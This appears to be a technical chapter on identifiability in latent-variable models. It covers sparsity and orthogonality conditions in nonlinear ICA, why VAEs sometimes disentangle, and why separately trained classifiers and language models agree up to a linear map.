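In many datasets, each factor plausibly affects only some of the measurements. A biological process involves some genes, and a topic makes some words more frequent. Mixing two factors tends to destroy such a pattern. Take two independent Gaussian factors and five measurements, with the loadings on the left. The matrix on the right gives the loadings after a 45° rotation of the factors:

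$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \\ 1.41 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices fit the data equally well, but the first has six nonzero entries and the second has nine. Every other rotation gives at least nine, except quarter turns, which only relabel the factors and flip signs. A learner that looks for the matrix with the fewest nonzero entries therefore recovers both factors, even though they are Gaussian.

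With only two measurements, the same strategy can fail:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 1.41 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now both matrices have three nonzero entries, because the rotation creates a zero in one row while it removes the zero in the other.

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* gives a sufficient condition for identifiability in linear mixtures of Gaussian factors. For every set of two or more factors, the number of measurements that the set affects, minus the rank of an overlap matrix, must exceed the number of measurements that any single factor in the set affects. The overlap matrix contains the rows of the set's loading matrix in which more than one factor has a nonzero loading, with each nonzero loading replaced by one. In the first example, $5 - 1 = 4$ exceeds 3, but in the second, $2 - 1 = 1$ is less than 2.

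The first four measurements in the larger example are anchor features, which each depend on only one factor. Linear factor analysis has long used them. An older remedy for the rotation problem was to require a triangular loading matrix. This singles out one solution but ties the first factor to whichever measurement is listed first, much as Darmois's construction does. Moran and Aragam describe a 2020 result by Bing and colleagues that needs only two anchors per factor, and the analyst doesn't have to know which measurements are anchors.

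In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) extended this result to nonlinear mixing and correlated Gaussian factors. They assume that each factor has at least two anchors, which depend on it through the same function. Each anchor is a noisy function of a single factor, so knowing the anchors determines the factors up to elementwise transformations. We can find the anchors from the data's covariance matrix, because two anchors of the same factor covary more strongly with each other than with any other measurement. This requires every factor's variance to exceed its covariance with any other factor. If every article about sport also discussed politics, for example, an anchor word for sport would covary as strongly with political words as with other sporting ones.

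Their method, the sparse VAE, gives each measurement a list of weights that select its factors, with a prior that pushes most weights towards zero. They tested it on two factors with a correlation of 0.6 and seven noisy measurements with the means

$$z_1,\; 2z_1,\; 3z_1^2,\; 4z_2,\; 5z_2,\; 6\sin z_2,\; 7z_1z_2.$$

The model started with five factors, switched three off and recovered the other two. An ordinary VAE recovered only the second factor well. The example goes slightly beyond what the theorem covers, because no two of these measurements depend on a factor in exactly the same way. Over many such datasets, the model kept recovering the factors well until the correlation between them reached about 0.4, then did worse as it increased.

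On real data, the sparse VAE predicted held-out film ratings and the words of scientific abstracts better than the methods it was compared with. One of its film factors grouped *A Bug's Life*, *Monsters, Inc.* and two *Toy Story* films. Such groupings make sense, but a simpler method, non-negative matrix factorization, also found interpretable topics. Moran and colleagues restrict their model to tables in which each column keeps its meaning. This suits gene data, where a column refers to the same gene in every cell, but not photographs, where the same pixel may show a face in one and the sky in the next.

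*Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) extends the sparsity assumption to several layers of hidden variables. These variables are discrete, and the identifiability results rely on sparse connections between neighbouring layers.

### When counting zeros is not enough

Anchors aren't always necessary. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* proves a theorem for nonlinear mixtures with as many measurements as factors. Its main condition is structural sparsity: for every factor, some group of measurements must have only that factor in common. Three measurements that depend on factors $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ satisfy this condition, since each pair shares exactly one factor, and that factor is different for each pair. Under the theorem's conditions, a learner recovers the factors elementwise if its mixing function has no more nonzero derivatives than the true one.

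But a sparse solution can still be false. Suppose the factors are Gaussian and the mixing is linear, with the matrix on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.41 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.71 & 1.22 & 0 \\ 0.71 & 0.41 & 1.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The triangular matrix on the right produces the same covariance, so it fits equally well, and it also has six nonzero entries. A triangular alternative exists for any values of the six true coefficients. For nonlinear mixtures, Darmois's construction provides such an alternative, in which the first measurement depends on one component, the second on two and the third on three.

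The theorem excludes these alternatives by also assuming, roughly, that zeros in the learned pattern do not come from contributions that cancel. This assumption involves the learned mixing function as well as the true one. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* describes it as almost always satisfied, but the triangular solutions violate it, and a learner that only counts zeros could return one of them.

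In simulations that met its assumptions, the method recovered the factors better than an unrestricted baseline. On drawings of triangles, it found four factors that visibly controlled rotation, width, height and grey level. But these experiments penalized the derivatives of the unmixing function, while the theorem is about the mixing function. The two can differ a lot. For example, the inverse of the left-hand matrix above has no zeros. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) lists further limitations of the original theorem. The condition must hold for every factor, and the guarantee fails if there are more measurements than factors or if some factors are dependent.

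### Sparse influences over time

A different kind of sparsity concerns how the factors influence one another. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) considers a video of a tree, a robot and a ball. The factors are the three horizontal positions, and the learner sees only the images and the commands sent to the robot. Nothing moves the tree. The robot's next position depends on its current position, the command and the tree, which may block it. The ball's next position depends on all three objects.

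Their model assumes that the factors are independent at each step once the past and the commands are known. Under a diversity condition, the argument behind the iVAE then leaves an unknown matrix. If each position has Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, this matrix can only rotate or reflect the factors. Rotating two positions into each other generally adds arrows to the graph:

| Coordinates in the model | Arrows from past coordinates | Arrows from the command | Total |
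|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, robot, ball | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Tree alone; robot and ball mixed | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Ball alone; tree and robot mixed | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Robot alone; tree and ball mixed | 9 | 1 | 10 |

A learner that fits the data with as few arrows as possible will keep the objects separate. If the command also moved the ball and the robot also reacted to the ball, the robot and the ball would have the same connections. The true graph and the graph that mixes their positions would then both have nine arrows, so sparsity could no longer separate the two positions.

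This approach still needs a time series or recorded actions, so it only reduces the demands on the data. An action that affects few factors resembles an intervention with an unknown target, and Lachapelle and colleagues treat such interventions as a special case. The extended version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024), drops the restriction to particular families of distributions and shows how to predict from the graph which factors may stay mixed. Both papers test their theory only on synthetic data. The later one leaves open how to use interactions that are sparse only in some contexts. For example, a robot can move a ball only when the two touch, but the graph contains an arrow from the robot to the ball at every moment.

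### Factors that act in orthogonal directions

Even when every factor affects every measurement, the factors may act in unrelated ways. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* uses the example of several people talking in a room with several microphones. Each person's position affects how their voice is recorded, and people normally don't coordinate their positions. The column $\partial f/\partial s_i$ of the Jacobian describes how the recordings respond to a small change in factor $i$. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) requires these columns to be orthogonal everywhere. One motivation is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost orthogonal, though real influences needn't point in random directions.

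The IMA contrast measures violations of this requirement:

$$c(f, s) = \sum_i \log \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}(s) \right\rVert - \log \lvert \det J_f(s) \rvert.$$

The determinant is the volume of the box spanned by the columns, and the product of their lengths is the volume it would have if its edges were perpendicular. The contrast is therefore zero for orthogonal columns and positive otherwise. Stretching one factor adds the same amount to both terms, so applying a function to each factor separately doesn't change the contrast. Nonlinear ICA can't determine these functions anyway. Averaging the contrast over the factors' distribution gives a score for the whole model.

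For the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the columns have lengths 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, and the determinant is 1. The contrast is $\log\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$.

The restriction rules out Darmois's solutions whenever at least two of the measurements are dependent and the true contrast is zero. These solutions have an invertible triangular Jacobian. If its columns were also orthogonal, it would be diagonal, so each measurement would depend on a single component and the measurements would be independent. A second theorem covers scrambles that map the factors to Gaussians, rotate them and map them back. If the true mixing function preserves angles, such a scramble has a positive contrast unless its rotation only reorders the non-Gaussian factors.

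But if the true mixing violates the principle, minimizing the contrast can favour false factors. The matrix above comes from the earlier example with $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_2$, where Darmois's construction gave the false factors $u$ and $z$. For totals up to 1, the Jacobian of the map from $(u, z)$ to $(x_1, x_2)$ has columns $(1/x_1,\ z/x_1)$ and $(0,\ x_1)$ and determinant 1, so the contrast is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + z^2)$. Totals above 1 give the same expression with $1 - z$ in place of $z$. The contrast averages about 0.13 for the false factors, well below the 0.35 for the true ones.

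In experiments with two factors and 1,000 random angle-preserving mixing functions, every Darmois solution a network learned had a contrast clearly above zero. When the true mixing function was a random neural network, its contrast grew with the number of layers but usually stayed below that of the Darmois solution. Adding the contrast to the training objective also improved recovery of five and seven factors. Most models fitted the data well with or without this term, so goodness of fit alone would not have identified the better ones. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* extends the principle to data with more measurements than factors.

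### How rigid the mixing function must be

Independent mechanism analysis rules out known counterexamples, but this does not prove that no others exist. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) studies how much different restrictions on the mixing function leave undetermined when the factors are independent.

| Mixing function | Restriction on the Jacobian | What independence determines |
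|---|---|---|
| Conformal | A rotation or reflection times a scale, which may vary from point to point | The factors, up to order, sign, shift and a common scale |
| Orthogonal coordinates | Orthogonal columns, of any lengths | The factors, if the mixing function changes smoothly from a known start and stays known near the boundary |
| Volume-preserving | Determinant 1 | Not the factors |

Conformal functions preserve angles. Liouville proved that in three or more dimensions, the only ones are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, rescalings and inversions in a sphere. The identifiability theorem for this case needs only mild conditions on the densities and, as in linear ICA, at most one Gaussian factor. There are many more conformal functions in two dimensions, but Buchholz and colleagues prove identifiability there too, for factors with bounded ranges and suitable densities.

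Volume preservation is far too weak a restriction to make the factors identifiable. It still allows the swirl that makes nonlinear ICA unidentifiable, because the swirl doesn't change any area. For ten factors, preserving volume imposes one equation on the Jacobian at each point, while preserving angles imposes 54.

Orthogonal coordinates, the class that IMA uses, fall in between. Polar coordinates belong to this class because changing the radius and changing the angle move a point in perpendicular directions. They also provide a counterexample to identifiability. If the angle is uniform and the radius has density $re^{-r^2/2}$, the Cartesian coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. One learner can return the radius and angle as the factors and another $x_1$ and $x_2$, both with a contrast of zero.

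Buchholz and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional. They prove that gradually deforming an orthogonal mixing function inside the factors' range, while keeping it fixed near the boundary, must either change the data's distribution or break orthogonality. If the function is unrestricted, a local swirl can deform it without changing the distribution. False solutions could still exist far from the true one. They conjecture that typical cases are fully identifiable, but leave the precise statement and its proof open.

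A stronger restriction is that the mixing function preserves distances as well as angles. Suppose the factors are a point's coordinates on a sheet of paper, and the observations are its position in space after someone has rolled up the sheet, which leaves distances along the paper unchanged. If two learners both flatten the sheet without stretching it, their coordinates differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift, and linear ICA can remove the rotation. Horan and colleagues (2021) established identifiability under this "local isometry" assumption. Their result requires independent factors, and Moran and colleagues contrast it with their own for that reason. Local isometry also fixes the units, since one unit of any factor must move the observation equally far everywhere.

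Kivva and colleagues proved in 2022 that factors following a mixture of Gaussians can be recovered up to an affine map if the mixing function is invertible and made of flat pieces, like the functions that ReLU networks compute. The simplest example is a single standard Gaussian. Within each piece, an affine map that preserves the Gaussian density must be a rotation or reflection about the origin. Neighbouring pieces must agree along their boundary, so they either use the same map or differ by a reflection, which would fold the space and make the function non-invertible. The whole function is therefore one rotation or reflection, which rules out a swirl.

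Dependent factors can still have independent support, meaning that every combination of their possible values occurs, even if rarely. Two such factors with ranges from 0 to 1 fill a square. Linear mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose sides are parallel to the columns of the mixing matrix, so the learner can recover the factors up to order, scale and shift. This fails with unrestricted mixing, because a swirl that fades out before the edges mixes the factors without changing the square's shape.

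Brady and colleagues (2023) assumed that each pixel in an image depends on at most one object. The links between pixels and factors aren't fixed, because a pixel can depend on different objects in different images. If no object splits into parts that act independently, a learner whose model satisfies the same assumption recovers each object's factors as a block. In a scene with two balls, the learner can't mix the position of one with the colour of the other, because some pixels would then depend on both blocks. The assumption fails when there are shadows or reflections, since a pixel can then depend on more than one object.

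### Why variational autoencoders sometimes disentangle

Variational autoencoders tend to learn decoders whose Jacobians have orthogonal columns, although they weren't designed to. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies of this effect. Rolinek and colleagues described it in 2019, and *Embrace the Gap* later connected it to independent mechanism analysis.

The preference comes from the encoder's noise. The standard encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate of the code, with a variance $v_i$ that it can choose. Passing through the decoder, this noise adds about $v_i \lVert J_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ to the reconstruction cost, where $J_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder's Jacobian and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the decoder's noise. The KL term adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(v_i - \log v_i - 1)$. With the best choice of every $v_i$, the total is

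$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\left(1 + \frac{\lVert J_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Rotating the code leaves its Gaussian prior unchanged but changes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, and this penalty is lowest when those columns are orthogonal. For small $\sigma$ and as many measurements as factors, the IMA contrast is the amount by which the penalty exceeds its lowest possible value. If the encoder's noise could be correlated across coordinates, the penalty would not favor orthogonal columns.

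The preference can also be for the wrong factors. In the earlier PCA example, the measurements were $2s_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 + 2s_2$. With $\sigma = 1$ and a linear decoder, the penalty is $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ for a code made of the true factors, but only $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 20 \approx 1.50$ for one made of their sum and difference, scaled to unit variance. The VAE therefore learns the same wrong factors that the two laboratories found with PCA.

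A VAE can disentangle the true factors when they act in orthogonal directions. For example, moving a white rectangle sideways changes the pixels along its vertical edges, while moving it up or down changes those along its horizontal edges, and these two sets of pixels barely overlap. But if the orthogonal columns of a linear decoder also have equal lengths, every rotation of the decoder gives the same loss, so training no longer favors the true factors. This may be one reason Locatello and colleagues found such large differences between random seeds, although their experiments didn't test it.

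### Can the data confirm the assumptions?

A common objection is that data can't confirm assumptions about a mixing function that nobody observes. The example with $u$ and $z$ supports this objection, since a low contrast there was no evidence that the factors were the true ones. Having few nonzero derivatives isn't conclusive either, because Darmois's construction produces a triangular pattern of nonzero derivatives for any suitable data.

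Different assumptions about simplicity can also lead learners to different factors. In the three-factor example, each measurement depends on only two factors, but the columns of the mixing matrix meet at 60°. A learner that favors sparsity and one that favors orthogonality could therefore get different results even with unlimited data. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* acknowledges that the sparsity assumption can fail in ordinary situations. If all the microphones are in one corner of a safari park, every microphone picks up almost every animal.

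Still, some assumptions have consequences that an analyst can test. If one hidden factor explains all the dependence between two groups of measurements and the relations are linear, the covariance matrix between the groups has rank one. With loadings of 1 and 2 in the first group and 3 and 1 in the second, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

up to the factor's variance, and its determinant is zero. A clearly nonzero determinant in a large sample would refute the assumption.

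Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, generalize this test to nonlinear relations without requiring an invertible mixing function. They replace the covariance matrix with the second derivatives of the log density, taken once with respect to a measurement $a$ in the first group and once with respect to a measurement $b$ in the second. If hidden variables $Z$ explain all the dependence between the groups, the matrix of these derivatives equals

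$$V_A(a)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z \mid a, b)\,V_B(b)^\top,$$

where $a$ and $b$ now stand for all the measurements in each group. The matrices $V_A$ and $V_B$ describe how the slopes of the conditional log densities respond to $Z$. The rank can't exceed the number of hidden variables, and normally equals the smallest number that explains the dependence.

This requires those slopes to be linear in $Z$, up to an offset, when the measurements are held fixed. The relation $X = e^{Z + \varepsilon}$ with Gaussian noise meets the requirement despite being nonlinear. Li and colleagues also bound the error when the requirement holds only approximately. If each measurement depends on a single hidden variable, their method finds which measurements share one and recovers the causal graph of the hidden variables, up to graphs that imply the same conditional independences. It doesn't determine the hidden variables'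 values, and passing the rank test doesn't prove that the assumed structure is correct.

Methods that use extra data also rely on assumptions they can't fully verify, such as a mixing function that stays the same in every environment. But data from another environment provide another test that could show the model is wrong. With a single dataset, researchers have to justify restrictions on the mixing function from knowledge of how the measurements arise, such as experiments showing which genes take part in a process.

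## Why do separately trained predictors agree up to a linear map?

Most large neural networks are trained to predict something, such as the object in a photograph or the next word of a text, without modeling hidden factors or how they mix. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that such networks still have a form of identifiability. If two of them make the same predictions and the labels are varied enough, an invertible linear map turns one's last hidden layer into the other's.

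### The theorem

The theorem covers models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x)^\top w(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(x)^\top w(y')}}.$$

Here $r(x)$ is the representation of the input $x$ as a list of $M$ numbers, $w(y)$ is a vector for the label $y$, and $S$ is the set of possible labels. In an image classifier, $r(x)$ is the last hidden layer and $w(y)$ contains the final-layer weights for class $y$. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next token (a word or part of one), and $S$ is the vocabulary. Contrastive learning with a dot-product score also fits this form, where the possible labels are the true partner and the negatives.

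Suppose two models, $(r, w)$ and $(r', w')$, give the same probabilities for every input. Choose a reference label $y_0$. Dividing $p(y \mid x)$ by $p(y_0 \mid x)$ removes the sum in the denominator, so

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = \big(w(y) - w(y_0)\big)^\top r(x).$$

The second model gives the same ratio, so

$$\big(w(y) - w(y_0)\big)^\top r(x) = \big(w'(y) - w'(y_0)\big)^\top r'(x).$$

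Each label other than $y_0$ supplies one such equation. Take $M$ of them, and let the differences $w(y) - w(y_0)$ be the columns of a matrix $L$ and the corresponding differences in the second model the columns of $L'$. Then $L^\top r(x) = L'^\top r'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

$$r'(x) = A\,r(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ doesn't depend on $x$, so the same linear map works for every input. If the classifier also has a bias for each class, the map is affine.

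The proof resembles the one for time-contrastive learning but uses a reference label instead of a reference segment. Its diversity condition requires $L$ and $L'$ to be invertible, so there must be at least $M + 1$ labels. Roeder and colleagues consider this condition mild because randomly initialized weights almost never produce linearly dependent differences.

### Three labels, then two

Let two models with two-dimensional representations classify photographs of cats, dogs and horses.

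| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $w$(cat) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| $w$(dog) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| $w$(horse) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Representation of one photograph | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Scores for cat, dog, horse | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Probabilities | 9%, 67%, 24% | 9%, 67%, 24% |

With cat as the reference, the differences are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the first model and $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in the second. Therefore

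$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This $A$ maps $(2,1)$ to $(1,0)$, as in the table. If the models agree on all photographs, it also maps a photograph at $(-2,1)$ in the first model to $(-1,2)$ in the second. $A$ can change angles. Photographs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the first model are at right angles there, but at 135° in the second.

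Without the horses, the only log ratio is dog against cat, which equals $r_1$ in the first model and $2r'_1$ in the second, so $r'_1 = r_1/2$. The second coordinates no longer affect the predictions. One model's second coordinate could encode the animal's size and the other's an arbitrary nonlinear function of the pixels, and their predictions would still be identical.

In general, $K$ labels determine at most $K - 1$ directions. ImageNet classifiers normally have 1,000 classes, so their predictions determine at most 999. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 dimensions, so it can't satisfy the diversity condition. Language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions, though that alone doesn't guarantee the differences span the whole space.

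Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, work out what the predictions determine when the condition fails or the two models have different numbers of dimensions. The predictions depend only on the part of a representation that lies in a particular subspace, found by projecting the span of the model's weight differences onto the span of its representations. Two models make the same predictions exactly when invertible, mutually compatible linear maps relate these parts of their representations and the corresponding parts of their weights. The dimension of the subspace, which they call the effective complexity, is the same for all models with the same predictions. In the example, the effective complexity is two with three labels and one with two labels.

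### Agreement without a claim about the factors

The proof does not depend on how the data were generated. When $L$ is invertible, $r(x)$ equals $(L^\top)^{-1}$ times the list of log ratios, so the last layer contains the same information as the predictions, in different coordinates. Agreement between the representations is therefore no more surprising than agreement between the predictions. If someone labelled photographs by an arbitrary formula applied to the pixels, two networks that learned the formula's probabilities exactly would still agree up to a linear map. This agreement is called statistical identifiability, and it does not show whether the networks found the true factors.

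Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach this agreement. They measured agreement with canonical correlation analysis, in which the average correlation is 1 if each representation is an invertible linear function of the other. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, two networks with different random starts agreed almost perfectly. Other networks learned to match a patch from the top half of a photograph with one from the bottom half, and their agreement increased with training time, dataset size and network width.

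They also compared four published sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on about 2,000 sentences. The representations were more strongly correlated in the last layer than in three earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the last layers either, because the models differ in width and in how well they predict text.

### When a classifier recovers the factors

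To conclude that the networks found the true factors, we need an assumption about the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that the factors $s$ lie on a unit sphere and cluster by class. Each class $c$ has a unit vector $v_c$, and the factors of its members follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around it:

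$$p(s \mid c) \propto e^{\kappa\, v_c^\top s}.$$

All classes have the same concentration $\kappa$. The mixing function is continuous and never maps two settings of the factors to the same image. The class vectors must also not all lie in one hyperplane.

If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c_0 \mid x)} = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c_0})^\top s.$$

This is the earlier formula for the log ratio, with the true factors in place of $r(x)$ and $\kappa v_c$ in place of $w(c)$. The true factors therefore form another model with the same predictions. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, so a perfectly trained classifier must have $r(x) = As$ for some invertible matrix $A$. The exact probabilities it assigns to the classes therefore determine where an image lies within its own class.

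The labels do not have to be meaningful. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for DIET, which treats each training image, together with its augmented copies, as a separate class.

In simulations of ordinary classification with five factors, 100 classes and $\kappa = 10$, a linear function of the representation predicted the factors with an $R^2$ of 99.8%. The $R^2$ fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors and $\kappa = 50$. When $\kappa$ is that high, the examples cluster tightly around the class vectors, so few lie between classes, where the classifier's uncertainty is informative.

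Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in the image datasets used to test disentanglement and then predicted the other factors linearly from the networks' representations. For real photographs of a robot arm, the correlation between predicted and true horizontal position was 0.83, compared with 0.14 for predictions from raw pixels. For the simple shapes of dSprites, it was 0.99, compared with 0.92 from raw pixels.

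The theorem can't explain the dSprites result. That dataset has three shapes, so the predictions determine at most two directions of the 512-dimensional representation, and an object's shape is unrelated to its position. The position must be readable for some other reason, such as the architecture or the images. Most factors that human annotators had marked in ImageNet photographs were decodable above chance, but some, such as unusual brightness, were also decodable from untrained networks.

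### Next-token prediction and discrete concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, study language models under the assumption that discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate the text. The concepts may influence one another in any way, and different concepts may produce the same text, so the mixing function doesn't have to be invertible. Once the concepts $c$ are known, the context $x$ and the next token $y$ are independent:

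$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x).$$

Let $c_1, \dots, c_\ell$ be all possible combinations of concept values. Under the theorem's conditions, a model that predicts the next token perfectly has a representation of the form

$$r(x) \approx A\,\big(\log p(c_1 \mid x),\ \dots,\ \log p(c_\ell \mid x)\big)^\top + b.$$

The representation is therefore linear in the log probabilities of the concepts given the text, not in the concepts themselves. Besides the diversity condition, the approximation requires that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts. Changing the token must also have little effect on the probabilities of the concepts, both given the token alone and given the token and context together.

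With a single binary concept, such as whether a text is in French or English, the formula simplifies. Each row of $A$ sums to zero, so only the log odds matter:

$$r(x) \approx a\,\log\frac{p(\text{French} \mid x)}{p(\text{English} \mid x)} + b.$$

The concept corresponds to the direction $a$. A linear classifier can detect the concept from the representation, and adding a multiple of $a$ to the representation has the same effect as changing the odds that the text is French. Researchers have observed both in language models.

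The guarantee is weaker when there are many concepts. Twenty-seven binary concepts have about 134 million combinations, far more than a representation has dimensions, so $A$ has no inverse. The theorem then establishes that the representation is a linear function of the log probabilities, but not that anyone can recover all these probabilities from it. Liu and colleagues also build $A$ from differences in what tokens imply about the concepts, and the approximation error is small only when these differences are small, which makes the signal small too.

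They tested consequences of the theorem on 27 binary concepts, using pairs of words that differ in only one of them. For each concept, they computed the direction between the paired representations and trained a linear classifier. In several families of models, including Llama and Pythia, each classifier's weights aligned more closely with its own concept's direction than with the others. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because the weights of a classifier trained on such pairs should point roughly along the difference between them whether or not the theorem holds, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost orthogonal.

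Liu and colleagues also ran a harder test with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a representation by combining a few active features and receive no concept labels. For each concept, they looked for the feature that best matched the concept's estimated probability. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four types of autoencoder.

### Recovering only some concepts

A learner can also try to recover only a few chosen concepts. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, define a simple concept as a direction $a$ in the latent space. The concept has the value $b$ for inputs whose latent vector $s$ satisfies $a^\top s = b$. These vectors form a flat slice of the space, called an affine subspace. The learner has an unfiltered dataset and several datasets filtered, with Gaussian noise, for particular values of one or more concepts.

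Suppose the concept is the redness of an object, $t = a^\top s$, and the noise has variance 1. Filtering for redness $b$ multiplies the density by a term proportional to $e^{-(t-b)^2/2}$, so the log density ratio to the unfiltered data is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}t^2 + bt + \text{constant}.$$

With $b = 1$, this ratio is the same for $t = 0$ and $t = 2$. A second filtered dataset with $b = 3$ removes the ambiguity, because subtracting the first ratio from the second leaves $2t$ plus a constant. One concept therefore takes three datasets in total.

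For $n$ concepts, $n + 2$ sufficiently varied datasets are typically enough, whatever the dimension of the latent space. With 1,000 latent dimensions, recovering five concepts typically takes seven datasets, whereas recovering the whole latent space would take about 1,000 datasets. For any two concepts, some dataset must be filtered for the first but not the second. The learner then recovers the value of every concept up to order, scale and shift. In simulations with two to four concepts, Rajendran and colleagues measured $R^2$ values of at least 0.94.

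They also applied the framework to LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, assuming that training had already produced a linear representation of truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, the unmodified model scored 25.7%. Adding the average difference between the representations of true and false answers raised the score to 28.8%, and adapting the added vector to each question raised it to 29.5%. Adding a random direction gave 25.8%. The experiment supports the assumption that a useful direction for truthfulness exists, but it doesn't test the theorem, because LLaMA wasn't trained on datasets filtered in the way the theorem requires.

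### Properties that hold in all models or none

Researchers have long noticed that pairs of words related in the same way differ by parallel vectors. In a language model, for example, $w(\text{easiest}) - w(\text{easy})$ may be parallel to $w(\text{luckiest}) - w(\text{lucky})$. Marconato and colleagues ask whether, if one model has such a property, every model that makes the same predictions has it too.

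For parallel vectors, the answer follows from the log ratios. If the first difference is $\beta$ times the second, then in every context

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easiest} \mid x)}{p(\text{easy} \mid x)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{luckiest} \mid x)}{p(\text{lucky} \mid x)}.$$

This is about predictions, so it holds in every model that makes the same ones. But it constrains only the part of each vector that affects the predictions. Suppose the third coordinate of $r(x)$ is always zero. Then a model with the differences $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 0)$ makes the same predictions as one with $(1, 0, 5)$ and $(2, 0, -3)$, but the two differences are parallel only in the first model.

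The all-or-none theorem concerns questions that one can append to a text. Take a text $t$ and a query $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?", and write $tq$ for the text followed by the query. The model represents the query linearly if there are a matrix $A_q$ and a vector $a_q$ such that, for every text,

$$r(tq) = A_q\,r(t) + a_q.$$

The definition that Marconato and colleagues use requires this only in the directions that matter for the chosen answers. If a second model satisfies the diversity condition and has $r' = Br$, substitution gives

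$$r'(tq) = B A_q B^{-1}\, r'(t) + B a_q.$$

The second model therefore also represents the query linearly, with a different matrix. The argument works in reverse too, so either all models with these predictions represent the query linearly or none does. Instead of the diversity condition, the full theorem requires that the property involve only directions that affect the predictions. It also implies that if a linear classifier applied to $r(t)$ can reproduce the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the query, a linear classifier can do so in every model that makes the same predictions.

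This explains why a linear property found in one model would recur in others that make the same predictions, but not why it occurs in the first place, since it could also be absent from all of them. Liu and colleagues offer a possible reason, which depends on their assumptions about how concepts generate text. Not every geometric property is shared. In the animal example, the differences for dog and horse are at right angles in the first model and at 45° in the second, so orthogonal concept directions in one model don't imply orthogonal directions in another.

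Language models show more regularity than the theorem guarantees. Researchers often see parallel vectors when they plot whole representations with PCA. If the components that don't affect the predictions varied a lot, they would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues therefore suspect that the diversity condition happens to hold in these models, or that the architecture or training method favors a smaller set of solutions. Their theorem also assumes identical predictions and a shared vocabulary, while real models' predictions are at best nearly equal.

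### What a linear probe can establish

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier that predicts a known quantity from a network's representation while the network stays unchanged. Even if the representation is exactly $As$, a probe can't determine which quantities are the true factors, although researchers often take a successful probe as evidence that the network has learned one. In the earlier PCA example, probes on either laboratory's output would recover $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_1 + s_2$ and any other weighted sum perfectly, so the choice of labels determines which of these a probe finds.

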